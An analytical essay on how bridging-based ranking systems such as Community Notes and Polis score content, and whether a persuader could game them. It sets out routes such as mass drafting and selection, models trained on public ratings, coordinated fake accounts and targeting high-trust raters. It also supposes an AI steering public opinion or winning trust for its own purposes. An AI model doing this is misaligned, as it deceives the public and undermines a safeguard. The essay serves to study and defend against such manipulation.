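# Could a capable persuader optimize content for bridging-based ranking?

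## What is bridging-based ranking, and who might try to exploit it?

Bridging-based ranking orders online content to favour items that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other. It is an alternative to engagement-based ranking, the method behind most social media feeds. These feeds use a recommender system, software that picks a few posts for each user from an enormous pool, and most such systems pick the posts the user seems most likely to click, like, share or comment on. In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, the technology researcher Aviv Ovadya (2022) argued that engagement-based ranking rewards people for being divisive, because anger and alarm hold attention and so politicians, journalists and anyone else who depends on attention have a reason to provoke them. He acknowledged that scholars disagree about how much recommender systems divide people, and assumed that the choice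 of ranking makes some difference.

Suppose a network has two camps of a hundred users each, green and blue, and two articles about immigration. The first mocks the blue position, and ninety greens and five blues like it. The second explains what each camp is worried about, and forty-five users on each side like it. An engagement ranker choosing for a green user uses the likes of similar users, so it ranks the first article higher, by ninety likes to forty-five. The first article also wins on total likes, by ninety-five to ninety. A bridging ranker might score each article by its likes from the camp that likes it less, in which case the second article wins by forty-five to five.

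Real systems are less crude. Community Notes on X, the best known, infers who disagrees with whom from past ratings instead of starting with labelled camps. But the same intuition applies. Ovadya's own illustration also has a green and a blue party, and a post from outside the green party ranks highest for a green reader because it is the only one that members of both parties like.

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) treated the idea more formally in *Bridging Systems*. Their stated goal is to increase mutual understanding and trust across divides, which should leave room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. They say explicitly that this does not mean "making everyone believe the same things". One of their examples is the perception gap, people's tendency to think their opponents' beliefs are further from their own than they really are. A post that closes this gap changes what readers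 believe about the other side, but not their own views on the issue. Steering, which means moving an audience's opinion in a direction the persuader chose beforehand, therefore falls outside the purpose of bridging, even if both camps are pleased with the result.

A platform cannot observe understanding or trust directly, so it needs a proxy. The most common is diverse approval, meaning approval from raters on different sides of a divide. Ovadya and Thorburn also discuss surveys and content analysis as possible signals. Ovadya, though, saw an advantage in ranking that ignores content, since platforms often have little capacity to understand the local languages of the regions where recommender systems do the most harm. Such a ranker uses only the pattern of reactions, so it misses anything in an article that the raters fail to notice.

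### Where platforms use it

Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Users write short notes on posts they consider misleading, usually with links to sources, and other users, called raters, mark each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, Keith Coleman of the Community Notes team recalled that COVID was an early test case. He said the topic was polarizing, and the team wanted something on it that even people who normally disagree would find helpful.

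The pilot version, which did not yet use bridging, displayed the notes with the most helpful ratings, regardless of who gave them. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies showing that contributors tended to rate notes from political opponents as unhelpful and notes from their own side as helpful. The bridging algorithm was the response to this. It places raters along a spectrum of opinion based on their past ratings, and shows a note publicly only if it gets enough helpful ratings from people with opposing viewpoints.

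*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) analysed the public Community Notes data up to January 2025, which covered 1.85 million notes and 126.9 million ratings, and found that only 7.9% of the notes had the status that puts them on display. (Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes and a fifth was an intern there, which gives them good access and also a stake.) Because so few notes are displayed, a writer who wants to be read has reason to study how they are selected.

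Notes that pass reduce engagement with the posts they appear on. In randomized tests cited in the review by Mohammadi and colleagues, users who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or share the post above it. The overall effect may be modest, though, because one study in the review found that notes took an average of 15 hours to be published, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. These findings don't show whether a note changes anyone's opinion on the underlying issue.

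Other companies have followed X. Selvam and colleagues, in a July 2026 paper, list Meta, TikTok and Google as users of similar systems. TikTok calls its version Footnotes, and Google's adds notes to YouTube videos. Meta's move drew the most attention because it came with a large retreat from content moderation in the United States, which Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark* attributes partly to fear of the incoming Trump administration. Mark Zuckerberg publicly explained the move by saying "We've seen this approach work on X", according to *Fact-checking or Community Notes?* (2025), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). Meta began testing notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in March 2025 and dropped outside fact-checkers for its US users, so more now depends on the bridging score. Many members of the International Fact-Checking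 Network, a body of more than 150 publications, had been part of Meta's programme until then, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR).

Selvam and colleagues know of only two companies, X and Meta, that have disclosed a bridging algorithm for fact-checking, and both use the same core method. Precise claims about how a writer could exploit a bridging score therefore apply to those two, and extend to TikTok and YouTube only by analogy.

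Outside social media, the main example is Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations. Participants submit comments and vote on one another's. Polis groups participants by their voting patterns and shows how much support each comment has in each group, so organizers can find the comments that do well in every group. Taiwan has used it in making digital policy.

Ranking an entire feed by bridging, which is what Ovadya mainly had in mind, is the least documented use. In 2022 he knew of no perfect public example, though he saw reasons to believe that Facebook was experimenting with moving up comments that drew positive reactions from a diverse audience. The four companies on Selvam and colleagues' list use bridging to select notes about content, a much more modest use than ranking the content itself. For now, then, someone who exploited the documented systems would usually gain only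 a sentence or two under somebody else's post.

### The case for it as a defence against persuasion

Some of the interest in bridging comes from people who worry about AI. In his late 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for what he calls defensive acceleration, which means building technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without handing more power to a central authority. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, interviewed him about it in 2024 and listed among the topics how to identify what everyone will agree is misinformation without having to trust anyone, which is roughly what Community Notes attempts.

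In his follow-up essay, *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?* (the Chinese translation of "d/acc: one year later"), Buterin (2025) considers what an AI would do if it were taking over the world. It would hack our computers, create a super-plague, and try to persuade us either to trust it or to distrust one another. He proposes information defence against this last threat. He also presents Community Notes as a social tool for highly adversarial environments and Polis as one for reasonably cooperative ones.

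Bridging-based ranking is attractive because it has no editorial board to capture and because it resists ballot-stuffing. Buterin considers central authorities a risk in themselves, and cites the years the World Health Organization took to acknowledge that COVID spreads through the air. He had already praised Community Notes in 2023 for resembling certain crypto projects in its decentralized approach and dependence on community involvement, as Blockworks reported in *Vitalik Buterin offers rosy views on Twitter’s Community Notes*. An attacker can beat an ordinary vote with enough fake upvotes, but under bridging, as Selvam and colleagues explain, the upvotes have to come from accounts that appear to disagree with each other, which takes some understanding of how people on the platform rate.

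Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes extending the approach to the whole internet, as "community notes for everything". A short card of context would appear beside a doubtful claim, but only where a large consensus of readers would find the card helpful. AI systems would write the cards, and other AI systems would predict which ones readers will approve. A card could then go live before many people had rated it, with readers' actual reactions as a later check. Forethought acknowledges that AI could also make matters much worse, but leaves those risks for another article.

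Buterin and Forethought both reason from how bridging systems are designed, and neither tests one against a strong persuader. Buterin's wording also reveals a gap in the argument. An AI that tries to make people distrust one another will do badly under bridging, because a message that turns greens against blues loses the blues' support. But a bridging ranker promotes messages that make both groups warm to the speaker, so an AI trying to win people's trust faces no such penalty.

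### The persuader and its two routes

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop reflecting the goal once people optimize for the measure. For example, when YouTube made watch time its main metric in 2012, video makers had a new reason to make longer videos, whether or not viewers benefited.

Ovadya, who gives the YouTube example, bases his hopes for bridging on the same responsiveness. He argues that politicians and journalists will change what they produce if ranking rewards something different. Many of them would presumably get better at explaining things to opponents, but others might only get better at winning approval, and it is hard to see how to encourage the first without the second.

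In February 2025 Elon Musk, the owner of X, wrote that Community Notes were "increasingly being gamed by governments and legacy media", a remark that CITP connects with the war in Ukraine. His post proves little, but governments would be obvious candidates to try to exploit the ranking, as would campaigns, lobbies and companies. A capable AI system could do the work for any of them or for its own purposes.

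A persuader, human or machine, that wants both camps to support a particular immigration bill can afford to write many drafts and discard most of them. Forethought roughly estimates that the AI work of covering one tweet, from deciding whether a note is needed to drafting it, costs one to ten cents with high-quality models, so a hundred drafts would cost one to ten dollars. The persuader can also predict how people will react without publishing a draft. X releases its scoring code and, after 48 hours, the ratings, so an outsider can rerun the algorithm and train a model on what past raters liked. X's developer terms forbid outsiders to train models on the text of notes, but a persuader willing to deceive the public may ignore them.

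Patience also helps a persuader. Contributors to Community Notes need at least six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record, and they must start by rating other people's notes. They can write notes once their ratings have matched the final verdicts often enough. These requirements deter people in a hurry, but a program can rate sensibly for as long as it takes. A persuader can hide its aim too, because X does not link contributors' notes to their public profiles. Mohammadi and colleagues cite evidence that this anonymity made contributions more neutral and raised their quality, but it also stops readers from connecting a note with what its author argues for in ordinary posts on X. AI authorship is not an obstacle in itself, because bots already write notes on X, subject to the same human approval as everyone else.

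Such a persuader can get a high score by writing text that raters on both sides honestly approve of, or by faking the ratings. To fake them, it can use accounts that pose as members of opposite camps and then coordinate to approve the same text, a tactic Selvam and colleagues call synthetic consensus.

Honest approval is the main question because it gives the platform so little evidence of manipulation. Accounts that vote together leave a pattern, and X looks for it. But suppose a third immigration article wins forty-five likes from each camp, as the second did, and its author chose every fact to make the bill look like the natural compromise. The two articles have identical ratings, so a ranker that uses only ratings has to treat them alike.

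It is much less clear whether anyone can write that third article reliably. Both camps have to approve of the text, it has to still favour the bill despite whatever was needed to please them, and it has to move readers towards the bill. A persuader could easily win both camps' approval without changing readers' views of the bill.

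## How does the score tell broad approval from one-sided approval?

The bridging algorithm in Community Notes uses only past ratings. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the paper in which Twitter staff presented the method, arranges these ratings in a large, mostly empty table. Each rater has a row, each note has a column, and an entry records how a rater marked a note. An entry is 1 for helpful, 0 for not helpful and, in the current system, 0.5 for somewhat helpful. The algorithm has to work out from this table who usually disagrees with whom and which notes win approval despite those disagreements.

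The score distinguishes broad from one-sided approval using matrix factorization, which explains a table of ratings by a few numbers learned for each rater and each item. The method became famous through the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how users would rate films from their own and other people's past ratings. Community Notes needs one score per note rather than a different prediction for each person, so it keeps the part of the prediction that is the same for every rater. The core of the method was still in use in 2026, when *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* took its note scores from the same model by running X's official code on the data of 5 May 2026.

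### The model

The model predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = global average + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The global average is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful. The rater intercept is one person's leniency, so a helpful mark from someone who approves of nearly everything counts for little. The two factors are the rater's and the note's positions on the main line of disagreement. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up; if they are on opposite sides, it goes down. The note intercept, which is the bridging score, is the part of a note's approval that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains.

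A computer adjusts all the numbers little by little until the predictions are as close as possible to the actual ratings. It measures closeness by adding up the squared errors, so one large error counts more than several small ones. Raters who approve of the same notes end up with similar factors, without anyone labelling them.

Each factor is a single number, so the model can represent only one line of disagreement. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second dimension, but it reduced the typical error on ratings set aside for testing only from 0.076 to 0.073. Their dataset was small (3,261 raters after filtering), and they expected to add dimensions as it grew, but Selvam and colleagues report that the production system still uses one. In American data, this dimension usually resembles the left-right divide. The model infers it from rating behaviour, though, and Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri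 (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, warn against reading it as a direct measure of ideology because it may also reflect other kinds of disagreement.

### Two notes with 90% approval

This example assumes that every rater has a position of either -0.5 or +0.5, based on many earlier ratings, and that no rater is unusually lenient. It uses an illustrative baseline of 0.4 and omits the penalty that the real system adds.

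Note A gets 18 helpful ratings from the raters at +0.5 and 2 unhelpful ones from the raters at -0.5. Note B gets 9 helpful ratings out of 10 from each side. Both have 18 helpful ratings out of 20, so Birdwatch would have displayed both under its original rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful.

We can plot each note's average rating against the raters' positions and fit a straight line. For note A, the average rises from 0 on the left of the graph to 1 on the right, so the line crosses the centre at 0.5. For note B, the average is 0.9 on both sides, so the line is flat at 0.9. The bridging score is the line's height at the centre minus the baseline of 0.4, which gives 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B. The line's slope is the note factor, which is 1 for A and 0 for B.

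A flat line at 0.9 would have missed two of note A's ratings badly, with a total squared error of 1.8. The sloping line has no error, so the fit attributes A's popularity to viewpoint, and only the remainder goes into the score.

More supporters on the friendly side would hardly change the score here. Another hundred helpful ratings from raters at +0.5 would leave A's score at 0.1. If one of the two opponents had rated the note helpful, the score would have been 0.35, and if both had, 0.6. A writer who already has one camp's support would therefore do best to put all further effort into persuading the other.

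But the line also lets higher approval in one camp make up for lower approval in the other. In this example, a note reaches the display threshold of about 0.40 if the two approval rates average at least 80%. That could mean 80% on each side, or everyone on one side and 60% on the other. So a persuader can leave a sizeable minority of the other camp unconvinced if nearly all of its own camp approves.

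The single dimension hides another weakness of Note B. One rater in ten on each side disliked it. Those raters may have nothing in common, or they may all belong to one group spread across both camps, such as recent immigrants reading a note about immigration. The ratings on the graph and the score are the same in both cases.

### What the penalty adds

The real system adds a penalty for large numbers. It minimizes the sum of the squared errors, 0.15 times the squared intercepts, and 0.03 times the squared factors. A high bridging score is therefore penalized five times as heavily as an equally large factor. Wojcik and colleagues chose this because they cared more about keeping bad notes off display than about showing every good one.

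The ratio matters most if one side has not voted at all. Suppose the two opponents of note A never turned up. Eighteen raters at +0.5 gave ratings 0.6 above the baseline, and the data alone cannot settle whether the note is good or merely suits them. A score of 0.6 with no slope fits perfectly, and so does a score of zero with a steep slope. The penalty decides between them. At a ratio of five to one, the cheapest way to account for the ratings is a score of about 0.27, with viewpoint explaining the rest. If the two penalties were equal, the score would be 0.48 and the note would pass on the votes of one camp. (This assumes that both penalties are small enough for the fit to stay nearly exact.)

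The penalty also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, because the error from a few ratings is too small to outweigh the penalty on a high score. If, for illustration, the penalty weighed as much as five ratings, a note that both sides rated 0.5 above the baseline would score 0.25 after five ratings, 0.40 after twenty and 0.45 after fifty. The published formulas are imprecise about how the penalty scales with the number of ratings, and the version in Selvam and colleagues, read literally, would shrink all notes' scores in the same proportion.

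Notes with more ratings pass more often. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field study of notes on X, 18.7% of AI-written notes with at least ten ratings reached helpful status, compared with about 29% of those with at least fifty. The penalty may partly explain this, but there are other possible reasons. Busy posts attract more raters, and notes collect more ratings once they go on display and more people can see them.

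### From score to display

The 2022 code first dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who had rated fewer than ten notes. Notes scoring at least 0.40 counted as helpful, those scoring -0.08 or below counted as not helpful, and the rest kept the label "needs more ratings".

The code then ran the model a second time, without the raters it had filtered out as unreliable. Raters stayed in only if their early ratings matched the first-round verdicts at least 66% of the time. This test counted only ratings from a note's first 48 hours, before X published any data that the rater could have copied. Raters who also wrote notes had to pass another test, based on how well their own notes had done. These filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. The final score therefore reflects disagreement among people who had already agreed with the crowd fairly often.

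X has since added other checks. Selvam and colleagues mention a search for groups of accounts that rate together, a model that predicts whether a note's status will flip, and a waiting period in which provisionally helpful notes gather more ratings. A note therefore still usually needs a score above 0.40 in the core model, but that score is no longer enough. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), a note's status can change for two weeks and then locks.

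### The survey test of 2021 and 2022

Wojcik and colleagues tested the scores against the party affiliation of ordinary Twitter users, which the algorithm had not been given. They surveyed 7,387 users in December 2021 and 15,935 in April 2022, none of them Birdwatch contributors. In each survey, one random group saw a potentially misleading tweet by itself and another saw the tweet with a note, and both said whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. A third group saw the tweet with its note and said how helpful the note was.

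The December survey used 38 notes to compare the new method, matrix factorization, with the old 84% rule. People who saw notes picked by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes that passed the old rule. Among Republicans, 47% found the new method's notes at least somewhat helpful, compared with 35% for the old rule's notes. The difference was smaller among Democrats, at 75% compared with 71%.

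The gain came mainly from the side that had been less satisfied, which is the result one would hope for. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the margin of error on the 47% is about 12 points either way, so the improvement among Republicans may be due to chance. Twitter also used this survey to choose among several candidate algorithms, and the results used to pick the best candidate usually overstate how good it is.

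The April survey tested the chosen algorithm on 46 new notes, some with scores as low as 0.3. The notes reduced agreement with the tweet by 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Overall, 64% of respondents found the notes helpful, but the sample had about twice as many Democrats as Republicans, and the figure was 78% for Democrats and 48% for Republicans. That 30-point gap is much wider than note B's. The notes had bridged the contributors, a small and self-selected group, but the wider public was considerably more divided about them. The survey also included no notes chosen by the old rule, so the claim that bridging beats voting rests only on the December survey.

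The notes may have only partly corrected people. Readers of a note were less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, yet they rated the tweet about as accurate as before. Wojcik and colleagues speculate that people accepted that a specific fact was wrong but still felt the tweet expressed some larger truth.

Before each survey, the researchers rightly removed three notes with factual errors to avoid misinforming respondents. The surveys therefore did not test how people respond to a false note with a high score, which is the gap that matters most for a persuader. Writers had also had little time to adapt to the new algorithm. Twitter switched to it on 28 February 2022, and the April survey used notes from a four-week period shortly before the survey began, so almost nobody had yet tried to maximize the score.

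There is little later evidence on quality. Bertani and colleagues asked ten independent evaluators to judge 80 notes from the months before the switch and 80 from the months after. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 compared with 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant. The study also found that raters and notes were less clearly divided into two opposed blocs after the switch. However, it could not separate the effect of the algorithm from that of a growing and changing pool of contributors.

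### How few notes pass

Ordinary approval is much more common than bridging approval. In the data that Selvam and colleagues analysed, 59.7% of ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9% of notes had helpful status. Another 4.0% of notes had been rejected, and the remaining 88.1% were waiting for more ratings, many of them presumably permanently.

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, counted differently and got a similar result. Of 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024, 10.0% were displayed at some point, but 30.2% of those later lost that status, leaving 7.0% of all notes on display. Once a note was displayed, raters with views similar to the writer's gave it more support, and raters with opposing views gave it more negative ratings. Notes on political and health posts were more likely to lose their displayed status. A persuader interested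 in politics therefore has to win over opposing raters twice, first among the early raters and then among the larger group that arrives after the note is displayed.

There seems to be no platform-wide figure for the share of notes displayed in 2026. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the proportion of notes rated helpful had been broadly declining since May 2024. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submissions grew 1.59 times between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Raw approval is still high. Using the data release of 1 October 2026, *Fact-check?* (2026) found that 67.1% of ratings were "helpful" on the larger of two classes of notes written this year, which contains about 757,000 notes. That percentage can't be converted into a share of notes displayed, for the same reason that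 note A's 90% could not.

Most notes are left undecided rather than rejected, so the choice of post may matter as much as the wording. Even a perfectly balanced note on an obscure post will probably never get enough ratings from either side.

### Polis multiplies instead

The consultation tool Polis sorts people into groups before it looks for agreement. According to Ovadya and Thorburn, the software compresses participants' votes into a two-dimensional map that places people who vote alike close together. It then uses a standard clustering procedure to divide the map into two to five groups, choosing the number by a measure of fit.

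Polis's measure of "group-informed consensus" multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a comment. The product is roughly the chance that people drawn at random, one from each group, would all agree. In the table, notes A and B are the earlier examples, and notes C and D are the two ways of just reaching 0.40. The third column gives the bridging score without the penalty, and the last gives the Polis measure with the two sides treated as its groups.

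| Note | Approval on each side | Bridging score | Polis product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% and 0% | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 90% and 90% | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| C | 100% and 60% | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| D | 80% and 80% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Both methods rank B first and A last, but they differ on C and D. The bridging score ties them because it depends on the average of the two sides, while multiplication ranks the note with more even support higher. If any group rejects a comment completely, the product is zero.

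Polis could also detect the problem hidden in note B. If the dissenting tenth were recent immigrants who voted alike on many comments, the clustering might put them in their own group, and their unanimous disapproval would give the comment a low score. But if the two-dimensional map cannot separate a small group from its neighbours, that group will end up in one of the larger clusters.

A writer on Polis therefore has to find something that every group can accept, including small ones, and cannot make up for a hostile group by pleasing a friendly one. The groups form during the consultation, so the writer can't study years of past ratings in advance. But a writer who joins late can see on the map how people have already divided and write for those groups. The product also falls with each extra group, even if all approve equally. At 90% approval each, it is 0.81 for two groups and 0.59 for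 five, so it makes sense to compare comments' scores within one consultation but not across several.

### Scoring the text itself

A third approach uses an item's wording rather than votes on it. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest that a classifier, a model trained to recognize a property of text, could estimate how dehumanizing or contemptuous a post is. They point to a framework that lists more specific signs of polarization, such as generalized blame, keywords that refer to the opposing group, and the plural "you" and "they" in replies. A platform could rank posts with these signs below posts without them. The proposal is general, and there is no deployed system to examine.

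A classifier could score a post before anyone had read it, which would help with the shortage of raters. But a writer would then need only to put the right features in the text, without winning anyone's approval. Someone arguing for an immigration bill would have to avoid contempt and blame but could otherwise be as one-sided as they liked. Without votes from either camp, neither could object to a missing fact.

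A note's wording alone carries some information about how people will vote. As part of their work on coordinated accounts, Selvam and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a note's bridging score and factor from its text. Its predictions were moderately accurate, even though it did not see the post the note was about or follow any links. It could not check whether a source supported the note, so it must have relied on other features, such as topic, tone or the kind of source that raters tend to like.

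Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose a method between the two. A model predicts how different types of users would rate a draft, then calculates the bridging score from those ratings. To score well, a draft would have to please simulated raters on both sides, which is a stricter requirement than avoiding contempt.

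## Why might a high score stop tracking what it is meant to measure?

A platform might want a displayed note to be accurate, to be useful to readers, or to help the two camps understand each other a little better. The bridging score measures none of these directly. It rises whenever enough raters on both sides mark the note "helpful", whatever their reasons.

How closely ratings match the goal depends on the use. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applies the Community Notes formula to "agree" votes to find statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders have in common. An agree vote from each side is very nearly the goal of such a project. In fact-checking, the vote is a weaker guide, because a rater may call a note helpful not only because it is true, but also because it is short and polite or cites a newspaper the rater likes.

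Ovadya and Thorburn class diverse approval as a heuristic signal, which means people think it contributes to bridging but haven't established that it does. They describe the evidence for its validity as limited. Some early support on accuracy comes from a 2021 study of Birdwatch, cited by Ovadya, in which the ratings of enough users came fairly close to those of professional fact-checkers. But Birdwatch had not yet switched to bridging at the time, so writers had no bridging score to aim at.

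*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether bridging content improves relations between political camps. A browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 American presidential election. For one group of 1,433, it replaced posts on political and social issues with others that a language model judged valuable, interesting and engaging for both the average Republican and the average Democrat. The estimated effect was a reduction in partisan dislike, but it was not statistically significant.

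Taken together, the five feeds in the experiment reduced an index of partisan dislike by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. General social trust rose slightly, but empathy between the groups, which is arguably closer to what Ovadya and Thorburn mean by understanding, did not change significantly.

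The extension worked only on desktop computers, and a model predicted the approval, so the experiment may understate what bridging can do. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform changed its ranking, partly because journalists and politicians would adapt to the new ranking. That assumes they would become more constructive, but they might only get better at scoring highly.

Better relations are also hard to measure with one number. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which an intervention reduced partisan animosity but increased support for partisan violence.

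### Choosing the best of a thousand drafts

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimizing for a measure can break its link to the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional Goodhart can occur without any mistake or bad intent. An imperfect measure reflects other factors as well as the goal, so selecting the items with the highest scores also selects for those factors. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable.

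Suppose a draft's score is the sum of its quality and an appeal unrelated to quality, such as a pleasant tone. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts scores about 4.6. Quality and appeal each account for half of the variance in the score, so each typically contributes about 2.3 of that 4.6.

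Now suppose the writer can vary the appeal three times as widely. The standard deviation of the score becomes the square root of 1 + 9, or 3.16, and the winner scores about 10.2. But quality accounts for a tenth of the variance, so the winner's quality is only about 1.0. The table adds two more cases.

| Drafts | Spread of appeal | Link between appeal and quality | Winning score | Quality of the winner |
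|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | none | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | none | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 3 | none | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3 | correlation of -0.5 | 8.6 | -0.6 |

The score can therefore still be useful under optimization. In the first three rows, the winner is better than an average draft, and going from a thousand drafts to a million improves it further. But the score fails as a way to compare writers. A platform comparing the winners in the first and third rows would prefer the one that scored 10.2, although it has less than half the quality of the other.

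The extent of the damage depends on how much more freely a writer can vary appeal than quality, and on whether appeal comes at the expense of quality. Stray and colleagues had the first problem with a classifier meant to detect nuance in comments. They dropped it because it mostly picked up on comment length, and it is much easier to make a comment longer than to make it more nuanced. In the last row, appeal does come at the expense of quality, and the winner is worse than a draft picked at random. This would happen if the most important facts were also the most annoying to one of the camps. With this spread of appeal, any correlation between appeal and quality below about -0.33 makes selection harmful.

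Luck has the same effect as irrelevant appeal. Part of a note's score depends on which raters happened to rate it, and notes that have just crossed the threshold have had better luck than most. Some of them would fall back below it as more ratings came in, even if the later raters were no more hostile than the earlier ones. This may be another reason so many displayed notes later lose their status.

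### When the relationship itself changes

In the arithmetic above, the link between score and quality is the same for every draft. Extremal Goodhart occurs when that link holds for ordinary items but not for those with extreme scores. Suppose one draft in 500 contains a joke that both camps love, which adds ten points to the score and nothing to the quality. A writer with ten drafts has a 2% chance of having one. A writer with a thousand has an 86% chance, and that draft will almost certainly score highest, although its quality is likely to be little better than average. A platform that tested the score only on writers with ten drafts would find it reliable.

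Among posts about politics, approval from both sides may well be a sign of good faith. But the posts with the highest approval may not be about politics at all. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of puppy videos, and promoting those does nothing for political debate.

Community Notes seems to have dealt mostly with ordinary notes so far, not ones designed to please both sides. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found a correlation of 0.54 between note authors' positions on the main line of disagreement and those of their notes. Many authors evidently still write from their own side's point of view. Any past agreement between high scores and good notes is therefore weak evidence that the scores would be reliable for notes designed to please both sides.

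Causal Goodhart occurs when the people who use a measure intervene in a way that breaks its connection to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking skills. Scores on two related tests may both improve, but each is then likely to be a worse predictor of the other.

Something similar could happen with links. Notes that link to an external source have 2.33 times higher odds of being judged helpful, according to a study that Andreou and Sirivianos cite. This may be partly because careful writers both check their facts and add links. If X had software add a link to every draft, scores might rise, but the claims would be no more accurate. Raters could also no longer recognize careful writers by whether they included a link.

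In adversarial Goodhart, a score stops tracking its target because someone with a different goal exploits it. One version is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Raters on Community Notes earn the right to write notes by matching final verdicts, so a rater who wants that right might guess what the others will say instead of judging the note. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2026 paper arguing that consensus-based moderation pushes minority raters towards the majority view.

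A persuader has an easier task than the writer in the table, because it needs only a passing score and can use the rest of its effort on its own goal. Suppose 80 of its 1,000 drafts would pass, about the same proportion as real notes, and a draft's slant towards the immigration bill doesn't affect whether it passes. The most slanted of those 80 will typically favour the bill by 2.4 standard deviations more than the average draft. Without the bridging requirement, the persuader could use the most slanted of all 1,000, at about 3.2 standard deviations, so bridging would remove only a quarter of the slant.

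The assumption favours the persuader. A draft slanted towards the bill will usually lose votes among the bill's opponents, and the more votes it loses, the better bridging works as a defence. One of the most important unknowns is therefore how strongly slant correlates with lost approval.

Manheim and Garrabrant also model an adversary that is harder to detect. They name the model after Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will corrupt it. In bridging, this kind of persuader would submit only drafts for which slant multiplied by appeal is high. Suppose the persuader has 400 drafts about a bill, half appealing and half dull, with each half split evenly between support and opposition. If dullness and opposition count as negative numbers, the product is positive for the 100 appealing drafts in favour and the 100 dull drafts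 against, so the persuader submits those 200. An auditor who read them all would find equal numbers on each side, but the ranker promotes the appealing ones, which all favour the bill.

### Shared errors, hidden divides and safe topics

Bridging also has its own weaknesses because it relies on disagreement as the safeguard. If both camps believe the same falsehood, a note that repeats it may win 90% approval on each side, while a note that corrects it may fail with both. Ovadya and Thorburn raise a related case, in which some people on the left and the right share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority. They conclude that a platform may need extra constraints on what it bridges, and that bridging alone may be too neutral a goal where the quality of information matters much more than mutual understanding.

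Shared errors are probably more common on some subjects than others. Andreou and Sirivianos cite one study in which a small, politically balanced crowd matched professional fact-checkers on contested political news, and another in which crowd ratings of credibility were closer to journalism experts' ratings than to science experts'. This may be because partisan falsehoods give one side a motive to object, while a mistake about virology may bother neither.

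Another weakness is that the score uses only one dimension of disagreement. Twitter found little benefit from a second in a small test in 2022, but Andreou and Sirivianos found that adding one improved predictions of ratings not used to fit the model, while a third added little. They used X's data of 14 June 2026, which had 212.9 million ratings by 1.07 million raters. Their main axis is left against right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions, such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

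The new axis captured more than the notes' topics. A version fitted without any notes on COVID or Ukraine still helped predict how raters judged notes on those topics. However, Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that this doesn't prove the part that carries over between topics is institutional trust.

They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of those that were most neutral on the trust axis, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. The two-axis model gives the latter the same low scores as the one-axis model, so adding a second axis would not by itself get them published, and some may be worse notes. But the one-axis model records them as having weak appeal to everyone, which loses the information that people at one end of the trust axis liked them.

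A persuader benefits when people at one end of the trust axis don't vote. In the earlier example, eighteen helpful ratings from one political camp produced a score of only 0.27. Suppose instead that nine of the eighteen raters are on the left and nine on the right, and that all of them trust institutions. Because both political sides approve, the one-axis model gives the note about 0.6, well above the threshold. On the same simplified assumptions, a model with a trust axis would give it 0.27.

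A writer could therefore aim at people in both parties who trust the same newspapers and hope that nobody else rates the note. We don't know how often this would work, but a small minority of raters casts most of the ratings on X, so the votes on a note may not represent the public by party or by trust in newspapers.

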